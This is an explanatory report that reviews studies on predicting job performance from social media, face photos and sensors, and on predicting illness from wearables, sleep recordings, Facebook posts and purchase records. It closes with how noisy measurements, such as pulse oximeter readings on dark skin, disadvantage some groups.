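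If careless reading is the problem, a stricter procedure should improve the ratings, as it does for job interviews. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 81 of the students. In the unstructured condition, 18 recruiters gave each student a single score with no guidance. In the structured condition, 42 other recruiters had 20 minutes of training and then spent 15 minutes on each profile. They took notes and scored five qualities, including integrity and stress tolerance, on scales with written examples of low, medium and high behaviour. Two of these recruiters rated each student, and the researchers averaged their scores.

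| Outcome | Correlation with unstructured ratings | Correlation with structured ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Helping beyond the job | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Intention to leave | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The structured procedure didn't help. The correlation was −0.22, which was borderline significant and in the wrong direction. Agreement between trained recruiters was still only 0.30, and their ratings on the five scales largely reflected one overall impression. An interviewer can ask everyone the same question about work, but Facebook pages aren't written in response to a set question, so recruiters following a structured procedure may find little in them to assess.

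The 81 students and their supervisors' ratings came from the 2016 project, so the two papers share most of their evidence and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. With 81 people, the margin of error on a correlation is also about 0.22 either way, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit.

Other studies are more favourable. In one that Van Iddekinge and colleagues cite, Kluemper and colleagues (2012) had research assistants rate students' personalities from Facebook. The ratings of emotional stability and agreeableness correlated with job performance, but the sample was only 56 people. A commentary called *Cybervetting* (2022) agrees that Facebook is not useful to employers, but argues that LinkedIn is more promising because people write there about their work for a professional audience. It cites a study by Roulin and Levashina in which hiring recommendations based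 on LinkedIn profiles predicted who found a job suited to their degree or won a promotion. That evidence is partly circular, because other employers read LinkedIn too, and a profile that impresses a rater may also impress a hiring manager whether or not its owner is good at the work.

Output measures avoid this problem, but the findings based on them conflict. *Cybervetting* cites a study by Cubrich and colleagues in which salespeople with a company logo and a summary on their profile sold more. Mönke and Schäpers list the same study among those that found essentially no relation between profiles and performance. Both descriptions could be fair if a couple of features out of many predicted sales, but a couple of such results also tend to turn up by chance. Mönke and Schäpers conclude that the question is still open, which seems right for LinkedIn, but the best available studies of Facebook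 pages rated by recruiters found no benefit.

### From posts to personality to performance

Much of the hope for social media screening comes from the argument that digital traces predict personality and personality predicts job performance, so digital traces should predict job performance. *Cybervetting* calls the Facebook results surprising because research supports both premises.

Psychologists usually measure personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). Van Iddekinge and colleagues cite a study in which 11 students judged a person's personality from their website, and the students' average judgement had a mean correlation of 0.31 with that person's own questionnaire answers. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' own sample, extraversion was the trait that best predicted overall performance,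 with a correlation of 0.25 after they corrected for measurement error in the supervisors' ratings.

Call the first correlation *a* and the second *b*. If the trace carries information about performance only through the trait, then the correlation between trace and performance is

*a* × *b* = 0.31 × 0.25 ≈ 0.08

The trace explains about 0.6% of the variation in performance, the square of the correlation. If a firm hired the top half of its applicants by such a score, and both scores and performance followed bell curves, about 52.5% of its recruits would be above-average performers. Hiring at random would give 50%, and hiring by the ACT score from the same study, which had a correlation of 0.26, would give about 58%.

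Even the 0.08 isn't guaranteed. The correlation between trace and performance can lie anywhere within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of the product, which for these values is a range from −0.84 to almost 1. It can be negative despite the two positive links if the trace also reflects something that hurts performance. For example, a person who posts at all hours may be extraverted, which helps in sales, but also short of sleep. The correlation could also be higher than the product if the trace reveals something useful besides the trait, such as writing ability.

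The first step can also be much weaker in practice than in research, because one recruiter may make the judgment instead of a panel of 11. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues compared a single recruiter's ratings of students' conscientiousness with the students' own questionnaire responses, the correlation was 0.08. People also behave differently in different settings, as *Cybervetting* points out, and someone outgoing among friends may be reserved in the office.

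### Language models as readers

Software can improve on the 0.08 because it applies the same method to every profile and can read years of posts. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes an early test in which Peters and colleagues gave Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without training for the task, the models estimated the Big Five about as well as older methods built for it, though their accuracy varied between demographic groups. Other researchers have trained models on a collection of about 17 million Reddit comments with personality labels for their writers.

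GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and current models may well do better. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) criticizes earlier evaluations for relying largely on synthetic text or on labels from crowd workers. It gives GPT-4.1 Mini, a LLaMA model and DeepSeek transcripts of real, loosely structured interviews, and compares their estimates with people's scores on a validated questionnaire. This test is harder and fairer, but it still compares the estimates with questionnaire scores rather than job performance.

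Better models improve only the first step, predicting questionnaire scores from posts. If a model could reproduce an applicant's extraversion score perfectly from her posts, *a* would be 1 and the correlation with performance would be 0.25, the same as for the questionnaire itself. The questionnaire takes a few minutes, but she has an obvious reason to make her answers more flattering, which is the best argument for looking at posts she wrote for someone else.

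A firm could skip personality and train a model to predict performance directly from posts. The product of two correlations would then no longer limit accuracy, since the model can use anything in the text that helps. But the firm needs posts and trustworthy performance records for many employees, or the model will probably overfit, like the one built on 40 salespeople.

### Photographs

The largest study in this area, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), ran personality software on the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had earned an MBA from one of 110 American business schools between 2000 and 2023. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the software, which was trained on photographs and questionnaires from 12,447 volunteers. Its estimates correlated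 between 0.14 and 0.36 with what people reported about themselves. Guenzel and colleagues used a version that drew on data from 128,453 people.

The researchers combined the five photo traits into a single prediction of pay in the first job after the MBA, then compared the top and bottom fifths. When they adjusted only for graduation year, predicted pay was 8.4% higher in the top fifth for men and 11.8% higher for women. When they also adjusted for race, age, attractiveness, photo quality and business school, the gaps fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. In the same analysis, the pay gap between White and Black men was 3.5%.

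A gap like that can exist even when prediction of individuals is very poor. The five photo traits alone explained 0.1% of the variation in the ranking of the school a person attended among men and 1.2% among women. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but say that the same is true of the school rankings and grades that employers already use.

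The more serious weakness is that the pay figures are estimates, which a data company, Revelio Labs, derived from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two consultants with the same title and experience in the same office would get much the same figure, even if one was much better at the job. The study therefore shows that faces are weakly related to the kind of job people get. If interviewers favour some faces, software that predicts pay from faces will partly be predicting interviewers' preferences. Guenzel and colleagues list other people's reactions to a face as one possible explanation for the relationship, along with genes and hormones, and leave it to other researchers to identify the mechanism.

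Length of stay, taken from employment histories, is closer to what an employer wants to know. Men in the top fifth for predicted tenure stayed about 20% longer in their first firm, and women stayed 37% longer. These are sizeable differences, although a long stay may reflect contentment, caution or a lack of other offers.

They also used grades and test scores from several leading schools to check whether photo traits are just a proxy for academic ability. The pay gap remained, at 22% for men and about 16% for women. But the estimate for women comes from a sample of 217, and none of the five traits had a coefficient statistically distinguishable from zero. Assigning each woman five random numbers would have produced a gap of roughly the same size, because the method ranks people using whatever weights best fit the sample. This problem is small in the full sample of nearly 97,000.

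Critics reject the whole approach. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes it as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. An article from McGill University points out that software tested on 18 personality factors, using two small sets of photographs, will beat chance on a couple of them by luck. Guenzel and colleagues' sample is far too large for luck to explain their main results, but those results are still open to the objection that a real correlation with career outcomes doesn't show that the face reveals character. They say their work should not be read as a case for screening applicants this way.

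In a 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits their photographs suggest, and earn more when they do. These findings still concern only which jobs people hold and what those jobs pay.

### Scores that change with the source

Before asking whether a personality score predicts anything, an employer can check whether the same person gets the same score twice. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, did this for two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimated personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University and ran their documents through the tools between November 2020 and September 2021. They set the pass mark at a correlation of 0.90, which a standard textbook calls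 the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

Crystal's scores depended on the file format. When the researchers submitted the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across Crystal's four traits, and two were below 0.90. A few students' scores for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to about 60 with the PDF, while others roughly halved. Humantic AI's correlations on the same test were 0.98 or higher.

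Neither tool gave consistent scores when the source changed. Crystal's scores from a résumé and from the same person's LinkedIn profile correlated between 0.23 and 0.53. For Humantic AI, among the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.30, about what two unrelated sets of scores would give. People present themselves differently in the two places, but the tools let employers rank an applicant scored from a résumé against one scored from LinkedIn, as if the scores were interchangeable.

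The audit also found a form of the mistaken-identity problem in Humantic AI. When a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, the system stored the pairing and returned the same profile whenever that address appeared again, even if the rest of the document was different. In one case, it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

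A score must be stable to be useful, but stability isn't enough. For example, a tool that rated people by the number of letters in their surname would be perfectly stable. The results also describe two products as they were five years ago, and either company may have rebuilt its software since. Subscriptions for the whole audit cost about $3,000, so an employer considering a personality tool today could still run the same checks before buying it.

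### Sensors, browsers and commutes

Phones and wearables have produced stronger results, but for existing employees rather than applicants. Mirjafari and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiating Higher and Lower Job Performers in the Workplace Using Mobile Sensing*, followed 554 information workers with phones, wearables and Bluetooth beacons. Their model separated higher from lower performers with an AUC of 0.83. The workers rated their own performance in questionnaires, so the model may partly have identified people who think well of their own work.

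An AUC of 0.83 for employees doesn't carry over to applicants. Some of the useful signals, such as time spent at the desk, exist only once a person has started work, and a model that uses them measures how someone is doing the job more than it predicts how they will do it. An applicant could provide a sleep record from before she was hired, but the study did not test whether that would predict her sales a year later.

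In the early 2010s, the analytics firm Evolv reported that hourly workers who applied through a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, stayed longer than those who used the one that came with their computer. Rieke and Bogen describe another finding from the same period, that commuting distance was one employer's best predictor of tenure. People offered explanations for the browser result, such as that installing a browser shows initiative, but the data showed only a correlation. That correlation has probably weakened, since many people now apply on a phone using its preinstalled browser.

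### What would count as good evidence

A convincing study would measure job performance after hiring, preferably with data such as sales or error rates, or otherwise with ratings from supervisors who don't know the applicants' scores. Pay, promotion and success in another interview are weaker measures because they partly reflect how well a person impresses employers.

A test of such a tool would also have to include people the tool would have rejected. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and a firm hires only those who score in the top half. The correlation among the people hired will be about 0.19, because the low scorers are missing. To avoid this, the firm could score every applicant, hide the scores from everyone who makes hiring decisions, and compare them with performance a year later. This would also show how many good people the tool would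 have turned away. The Facebook study of 2016 came close to this design. The recruiters' ratings played no part in who got a job, so the results included students with low ratings.

A score based on social media, photographs or sensors should be compared with a good conventional method, because outperforming an unaided reading of résumés is much easier. Good conventional methods include structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and work samples, in which the applicant does part of the job. For the sales applicant, a work sample could be a mock call to a customer. If a firm's existing methods have a combined correlation of 0.40 with performance, as the standard measures did for basic duties in the Facebook study, adding a new score that has a correlation of 0.08 with performance and is unrelated to the existing measures would raise the combined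 correlation to 0.41.

None of the studies described here has tested a current language model this way on applicants' posts. The models have improved greatly since recruiters rated those Facebook profiles, so the old null results don't settle what software can now extract. A vendor's claim of 80% accuracy at guessing personality doesn't settle it either. Detecting a gain from 0.40 to 0.41 would take performance records for roughly a thousand recruits. Few employers hire that many people for one kind of job, but a vendor with many clients could assemble the records.

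## What social media, wearables and purchase records predict about patients

Medical researchers have the large samples that most hiring studies lack. Several recent projects link watch or sleep recordings from thousands of people to their illnesses, and most compare the new data with facts any clinic already has, such as age, sex and weight. This comparison matters because many diseases become more common with age, so a model that inferred only the wearer's age from watch data could still reach a respectable AUC.

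*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a foundation model that Apple trained on watch and phone records from about 162,000 volunteers. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data, and researchers then add a simple predictor for each condition. Apple's model uses 27 measures summarised by the hour, including steps, resting heart rate and walking speed.

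The researchers tested the foundation model on 47 facts about people's medical history and medication, comparing it with a simple model that used age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and the average and spread of the same 27 measures. The foundation model did better on 39 of the 47, with a median gain in AUC of 0.017 on those 39. The AUC rose from 0.814 to 0.826 for diabetes and from 0.799 to 0.847 for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, but fell from 0.805 to 0.792 for a history of cancer. Adding a second model, which uses the pulse signal from the watch's optical sensor, raised the AUC to 0.872 for diabetes and 0.860 for atrial fibrillation.

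The baseline already included watch data, so the 0.017 gain comes mostly from better software. The comparison doesn't isolate what the whole watch record adds to age, sex and BMI, which a patient would want to know before deciding whether to share it.

Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, do compare watch data with demographic facts alone. Google's model, SensorFM, learned from more than a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people. The researchers then tested it on 13,985 others, using 35 outcomes. These are some of the AUCs:

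| Outcome | Demographics alone | Watch data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Insulin resistance | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mild depression | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| High blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pre-diabetes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Currently working | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Covered by Medicaid | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

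Watch data predicted diabetes, insulin resistance and depression noticeably better than demographics did, but cardiovascular disease barely better and pre-diabetes worse. The results for heart and metabolic conditions typically varied by several hundredths between rounds of testing, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Adding demographics to the watch data changes almost nothing because SensorFM can already estimate age from the recordings, with a correlation of 0.92.

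The largest gains are in detecting how people live. SensorFM is far better at detecting whether someone has a job, smokes or is on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) than at detecting heart disease. A doctor can find out all three by asking, but an insurer or employer with the same recording would learn a good deal that the wearer never meant to disclose. SensorFM also did well at identifying people who take mental health medication (0.82, against 0.59 for demographics). Some of that performance may come from the drugs' effects on sleep and heart rate, in which case the model is detecting a treatment the patient's doctor already knows about.

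Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Stanford and Imperial College London, had less success with such models. In *OpenMHC*, they built open versions of Apple's model and an earlier Google model, and tested them on data from 11,894 iPhone users, many of whom also wore a watch. On a group of 12 medical conditions and risk measures, no model beat a linear formula that used age, sex, BMI and summaries of the wearable data.

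That test put the foundation models at a disadvantage. Only the linear formula received age, sex and BMI. Half the participants had contributed about a week of data or less, and the open version of Apple's model was trained on at most 3% as many hours of data as the original. The researchers also warn that their versions of the models may not match the originals. The Google-style model still clearly beat the formula on vital signs and blood measures, but the simple formula has been hard to improve on for most of the diagnoses a doctor would care about.

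### A night in the sleep laboratory

The studies above mostly detect conditions that people already have. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast new ones. They trained their model, SleepFM, on overnight recordings of brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from about 65,000 people. They then linked recordings from Stanford's sleep clinic to health records and tested forecasts on 5,019 patients.

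SleepFM's accuracy was measured partly with the C-index, which resembles an AUC for events that happen at different times. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who falls ill first. SleepFM reached at least 0.75 for 130 of the 1,041 conditions examined. For death from any cause, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a model that used age, sex, BMI and race or ethnicity.

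The gains varied by type of disease. The average AUC over six years rose from 0.62 with demographics to 0.72 with SleepFM for neurological conditions, from 0.74 to 0.79 for circulatory ones, and only from 0.73 to 0.76 for cancers. SleepFM's AUC for prostate cancer was 0.90, but the clinic's patients ranged from small children to the very old, and SleepFM received each patient's age and sex, so it could rank the risk of prostate cancer well just by picking out older men.

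These results are better than the watch models' on most diseases, but they come mostly from people whom doctors had referred for a sleep study. The researchers counted a diagnosis as new if it first appeared in the record more than seven days after the recording. SleepFM could therefore be credited with predicting heart failure that a doctor already suspected when ordering the study and confirmed two weeks later. The baseline also left out blood tests, medication and earlier diagnoses, which a hospital would have. Thapa and colleagues hope that such models will eventually run on wearables, but a watch doesn't record brain waves, which were the strongest signal for neurological and mental disorders.

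### Facebook posts and medical records

Before these models existed, researchers had tried to find signs of illness in social media posts. In 2018 a team led by Johannes Eichstaedt compared Facebook posts with the medical records of 683 patients from a Philadelphia emergency department, 114 of whom had been diagnosed with depression. According to Privacy International's *Researchers attempt to predict depression from Facebook posts*, the team matched each depressed patient with five who had no such diagnosis, to mimic how common depression is in the population. The signs of depression included hostile or lonely language and frequent use of words such as "I" and "me".

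When the model used only posts from before the diagnosis first appeared in the record, it had an AUC of 0.69, about as good as screening questionnaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that it worked best on posts from shortly before the diagnosis and became less precise when it included longer periods. The model was predicting recorded diagnoses, so flagging someone whose depression no doctor had diagnosed counted as a false alarm.

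A related project, *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019), tested a much wider range of illnesses. Merchant, Asch and colleagues analysed 20 million words from the Facebook posts of 999 patients and grouped the patients' diagnoses into 21 categories. They compared how well Facebook language and demographics (age, sex and race) predicted each category. Language alone predicted 10 categories better than demographics did, and the two together predicted 18 better than demographics alone.

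Predictions from Facebook data had an AUC of 0.74 for diabetes, 0.79 for pregnancy (among women only), 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. BMI alone predicted diabetes in the same patients with an AUC of 0.64. Only 49 of them had diabetes, so these estimates are rough. Patients who most often used a cluster of words including "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as those who used it least, but the confidence interval runs from about 3 to infinity. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that the link may be specific to their sample, which was 76% female, 71% Black and mostly aged 30 or under.

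The predictions were also based on all of a patient's past posts, including those written after the diagnosis. A pregnancy is easy to identify if the patient has announced it on Facebook, but her doctor probably already knows about it.

Later work has mostly been about mental health. In *Head versus heart*, estimates of depression from Facebook language correlated at 0.31 with people's actual scores, compared with 0.25 for estimates from age and gender. Adding the posts to age and gender raised the correlation to 0.32, and the share of variation explained from about 6% to 10%. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* reports that software could distinguish people with schizophrenia-type and mood disorders from healthy volunteers by their Facebook activity, more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalisation. Clinics have a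 harder task, because they have to tell ill patients from people who are only tired, grieving or worried. The researchers see Facebook data as a possible supplement to a clinician's assessment, not a replacement.

### Indigestion remedies before a cancer diagnosis

Purchase records might reveal an illness that the buyer hasn't recognised. Ovarian cancer can be such an illness because its early symptoms, such as bloating and abdominal pain, are easy to mistake for indigestion. *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* (Brewer, Hirst and colleagues, 2023), from the Cancer Loyalty Card Study, compared the shopping histories of 153 British women who had ovarian cancer with those of British women of similar age who did not. Two retailers provided the histories with the women's consent.

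The difference was largest eight months before diagnosis, when the odds of purchases including both pain and indigestion remedies were 2.9 times as high among the women with cancer. In a model that adjusted for contraceptive pill use and household size, indigestion remedies alone were linked to cancer nine months before diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 1.38 for each purchase. There was no significant increase for the two remedies combined in the same kind of model.

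The evidence is weaker than the 2.9 makes it seem. The researchers had trouble recruiting during the pandemic, so the comparison group had only 77 different women, each used about four times on average. They also looked at 24 separate months, which gave 24 opportunities for a striking result to arise by chance. The best AUC for indigestion remedies was 0.65, thirteen months before diagnosis, and this excluded anyone who had bought none in the two years. Only 63 of the 153 women with cancer had bought any, so an alert based on these purchases would have missed most of them.

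An earlier pilot, *Self-Care Behaviors of Ovarian Cancer Patients Before Their Diagnosis*, concluded that self-care purchases can't be used to diagnose the disease but might justify nudging a woman to see her doctor. A larger study, *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, should give a firmer answer. It aims to compare 1,450 people who have one of ten cancers with 1,450 who have none.

### Why a good AUC may not help a patient

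The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of a test's positive results that are wrong, even if its AUC stays the same. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a test flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity), which is better than nearly all the models above. If 10,000 people take the test, 100 have the condition and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 people who don't have it. Of the 1,080 people with a positive result, 90 have the condition, or about 8%.

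The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

share of positives who are ill = (sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the proportion of people who have the condition. With *r* = 0.01 it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.083. If *r* is 0.10, the same test gives 50%. A watch alert therefore means more for a man who has complained of palpitations than for someone with no symptoms, even if the software gives both of them the same alert.

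A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If all 1,080 people take another test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 81 of the ill and 99 of the healthy will test positive again, so 45% of the people who test positive twice are ill. This is a reasonable use of a cheap watch alert, provided that the second test is safe and the clinic has room for 990 healthy people. The first test also missed ten ill people, some of whom may now ignore their symptoms because their watch showed a normal result.

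The gains in the wearable studies look modest when converted into cases. This conversion assumes that the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, and that a clinic accepts false alarms for 10% of healthy people. For diabetes, Narayanswamy and colleagues found an AUC of 0.69 using demographics alone, which would catch about 28 of every 100 people with the disease. Their watch model, with an AUC of 0.76, would catch about 39. The median gain of 0.017 in Apple's study would mean catching about three more cases in every 100.

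Even a strong association with a rare disease leaves a person's risk low. Suppose one woman in 2,000 in some age group is diagnosed with ovarian cancer within a year. A woman whose purchases fit a pattern associated with 2.9 times the odds would then have a risk of about one in 700. A message urging her to see a doctor might still be worthwhile, because a visit is a small burden and a late diagnosis can be fatal, but it would needlessly worry nearly all the women who received it.

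### From prediction to better health

Acting on an accurate prediction doesn't always help the patient, and early detection can look beneficial even when it isn't. For example, a woman may have a cancer that will kill her at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find it at 68 because of her symptoms, her recorded survival after diagnosis is two years. If a screening test finds it at 65, her recorded survival is five years, even though she still dies at 70.

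Brewer and colleagues cite five-year survival of 93% for ovarian cancer diagnosed at the earliest stage and 20% at the latest. Part of that gap could arise in this way, and part because slow-growing tumours are easier to catch early. To find out whether earlier detection saves lives, a British trial offered screening to a random half of more than 200,000 women and counted deaths in both halves. Annual blood tests, followed up with scans, found more of the cancers early but did not significantly reduce deaths from the disease.

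None of the watch, sleep, Facebook or loyalty-card studies described here was a trial of this kind. They measured how well data predict a diagnosis, or in SleepFM's case a death, but nobody received different care because of a prediction. To test a watch alert for atrial fibrillation, researchers would have to randomise people to receive alerts or not, then compare the two groups' rates of stroke and of bleeding from the blood-thinning drugs that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes.

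Narayanswamy and colleagues took one step towards testing whether SensorFM's predictions are useful. They had a language model write summaries of 31 people's health data, with or without the predictions. Four doctors, who didn't know which summaries used the predictions, rated those that did as better and less likely to cause harm. The ratings did not differ significantly when the language model received people's actual test results instead of the predictions.

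The predictions may still have been worse than the tests. They covered sleep and mental health, while the test results covered only metabolic measures, so the two sets of summaries were based on different information. Ratings of whether the advice was justified also showed no consistency from one doctor to another. Most importantly, the doctors were rating written summaries, and a summary they rated highly might not improve anyone's health.

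### NarxCare and access to pain medicine

Some risk scores already influence treatment. US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. These are a kind of purchase record, and doctors consulted them long before anyone used them to calculate risk scores. NarxCare, made by the American company Bamboo Health, analyses a patient's entries for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, then shows doctors and pharmacists a chart of the patient's use and a set of risk scores.

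The main complaint on patients' behalf is that they can lose their medicine because of a high score. In Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, the pain specialist Lynn Webster says that overestimated risk may lead doctors to force patients onto lower doses or abandon them, which could make an overdose more likely. A list of prescriptions also leaves out the reasons for them, so someone recovering from two operations under different surgeons may have a record much like that of someone seeking extra pills.

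Bamboo Health describes NarxCare as support for a clinician's decision, and cites a study by independent researchers led by Gerald Cochran. They recruited 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and concluded that the score was a useful initial screen for opioid misuse. Clinicians were using the score well before that study, but Bamboo Health's *External Validation of NarxCare as Useful Clinical Decision Support Tool* acknowledges that no earlier published research had externally validated it.

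The study supports less than the company claims. In Bamboo Health's announcement, its president said the findings confirmed the tool's ability to help assess the risk of "unintentional overdose death". But the study compared the scores with misuse and substance use disorder, not overdose deaths, which are so rare that 1,523 people would be far too few to test the claim. Everyone in the study was also picking up an opioid, so it missed patients whom a doctor or pharmacist had already turned away, perhaps because of a high score, much as a hiring study misses the applicants a firm rejected.

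A larger test of a different tool shows how hard this kind of prediction is. Researchers checked an opioid risk score made by Epic, a health-records software company, against the records of about 705,000 primary-care patients. Within a year, 2,362 of them had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The score had flagged only 185 of those 2,362, and about 93% of its flags were false alarms. It did this poorly even though it separated the two groups excellently by the usual statistical standard and correctly labelled 99.7% of the patients who had neither outcome.

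A flagged patient's risk was still about 20 times the average, so the flag could justify offering naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses and does little harm to people who don't need it. But most flagged patients will not overdose within the year, so the flag would be a poor reason to refuse treatment to someone in pain. In Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, the researcher Nicole Fitzgerald argues that tools that could affect treatment need much more external validation before health systems adopt them widely. That seems right for NarxCare too, and the validation should examine what happens to patients after a clinician sees the score.

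### What a clinician could learn by asking

In a clinic, asking the patient would work better than using a model for many of the conditions in these studies. Erturk and colleagues took their 47 facts about medical history and medication from a yes-or-no survey, so the AUC of 0.872 for diabetes measures how well watch data predict participants' answers about diabetes. They suggest that such predictions could still make health apps easier to use, since people would have less to fill in.

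The models are more useful for predicting things a patient can't report. People with insulin resistance usually don't know they have it, and nobody can report a stroke that is five years away. But a blood test can detect insulin resistance, so a watch might instead help to decide who should have the test. It seems to predict insulin resistance slightly better than age and weight do, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.72.

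People also forget symptoms or think them too trivial to mention. In the loyalty-card study, women with ovarian cancer bought more indigestion remedies than women without it, but they were not significantly more likely to report having had indigestion. Brewer and colleagues attributed this to faulty memory. The finding is the best evidence here that a record can contain something patients leave out when questioned, although a doctor who asked what the patient had been buying might have got a different answer.

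Depression questionnaires depend on people reporting their symptoms accurately, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that people with different languages and cultural backgrounds may interpret the questions differently. Analysing Facebook posts requires no questions, but in Eichstaedt's study it was only about as accurate as the questionnaires, and it is no use for someone who seldom posts. Software can also analyse what people write when asked how they feel. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* describes promising results from having people describe their depression or worry in their own words, which lets them express themselves freely without requiring years of posts.

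A fair test would give one group of doctors the usual history, examination and blood tests, give another group the same plus the new data, and compare their diagnoses. None of these studies did this, so how much the new data would improve doctors' diagnoses remains largely unmeasured. The medical evidence is still stronger than the evidence for social media screening in hiring, because its samples are far larger and watch and sleep data have repeatedly improved on predictions from demographics, though not for every disease.

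The man with palpitations probably has more to gain from his watch than most of the people in these studies. He can tell his doctor when the palpitations began and whether coffee brings them on, but not what his heart did while he slept.

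## Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

The man's watch will help him only if its sensor works well on his skin and the model behind it was trained on people like him. The accuracy figures in the studies above are mostly averages over all participants, so a model with a good AUC can still be inaccurate for some of them. An input can work less well for one group if devices measure its members less precisely, if the same behaviour means something different among them, if many of them have no data, or if the outcome the model is trained to predict understates their needs.

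### Noisier measurements

Noise alone can put a group at a disadvantage, even when its members are just as able and the evaluator makes the best possible use of the data. Suppose ability follows the same bell curve in two groups of applicants, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The employer sees only a signal, which is ability plus random noise. The noise has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. The best estimate of an applicant's ability keeps only part of the signal:

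share kept = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

The firm multiplies each applicant's signal by 1/1.25, or 80%, in group A and by 1/2, or 50%, in group B. Applicants with an ability of 2 send an average signal of 2 in either group, but that signal becomes an estimate of 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B. If the firm interviews everyone with an estimate of at least 1.2, it interviews 84% of group A's applicants with this ability and 34% of group B's. Overall, it interviews 9.0% of group A and 4.5% of group B. Group B's rate is half of group A's, far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. If a clinic used a high estimate to trigger a test, it would miss more of the seriously ill patients in group B than in group A.

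The firm could ignore the difference in noise and interview everyone with a raw signal of at least 1.5. It would then interview more of group B (14%) than of group A (9%), but it would often choose the wrong people from group B. An applicant with an ability of 2 would have a 69% chance of an interview in group B and an 84% chance in group A, while an average applicant would have a 7% chance in group B and a 0.1% chance in group A.

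A better remedy is to measure group B more often. Averaging four readings with independent noise cuts the group's noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the same as the other group's. But averaging doesn't remove the error if a device errs in the same direction every time, as some optical sensors do.

A pulse oximeter is a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the finger. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that England's National Health Service gave to people at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with arterial blood tests, and measured skin tone with an instrument rather than by eye. At the same true oxygen level, the clips read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for those with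 light skin.

Even that small difference matters because the health service told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When patients' true level was 92% or lower, the clips read above 94% between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for patients with light skin and between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time for patients with dark skin, depending on the model. A small shift can have this effect when many readings fall near a threshold. If readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, raising their average from 93 to 94 increases the share above 94 from 31% to 50%.

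False alarms became less common with darker skin, so the oximeters weren't worse on every measure for patients with darker skin. The standard measure of an oximeter's overall accuracy showed no consistent pattern by skin tone, so a regulator who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the bias worse, so the rates may differ for people at home.

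Watches estimate heart rate with green light, which melanin absorbs, but the evidence that skin tone affects their accuracy is mixed. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of ten studies. Four found no difference by skin tone, four found lower accuracy for darker skin, and two had mixed results. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that a Garmin device's error generally didn't vary with skin tone.

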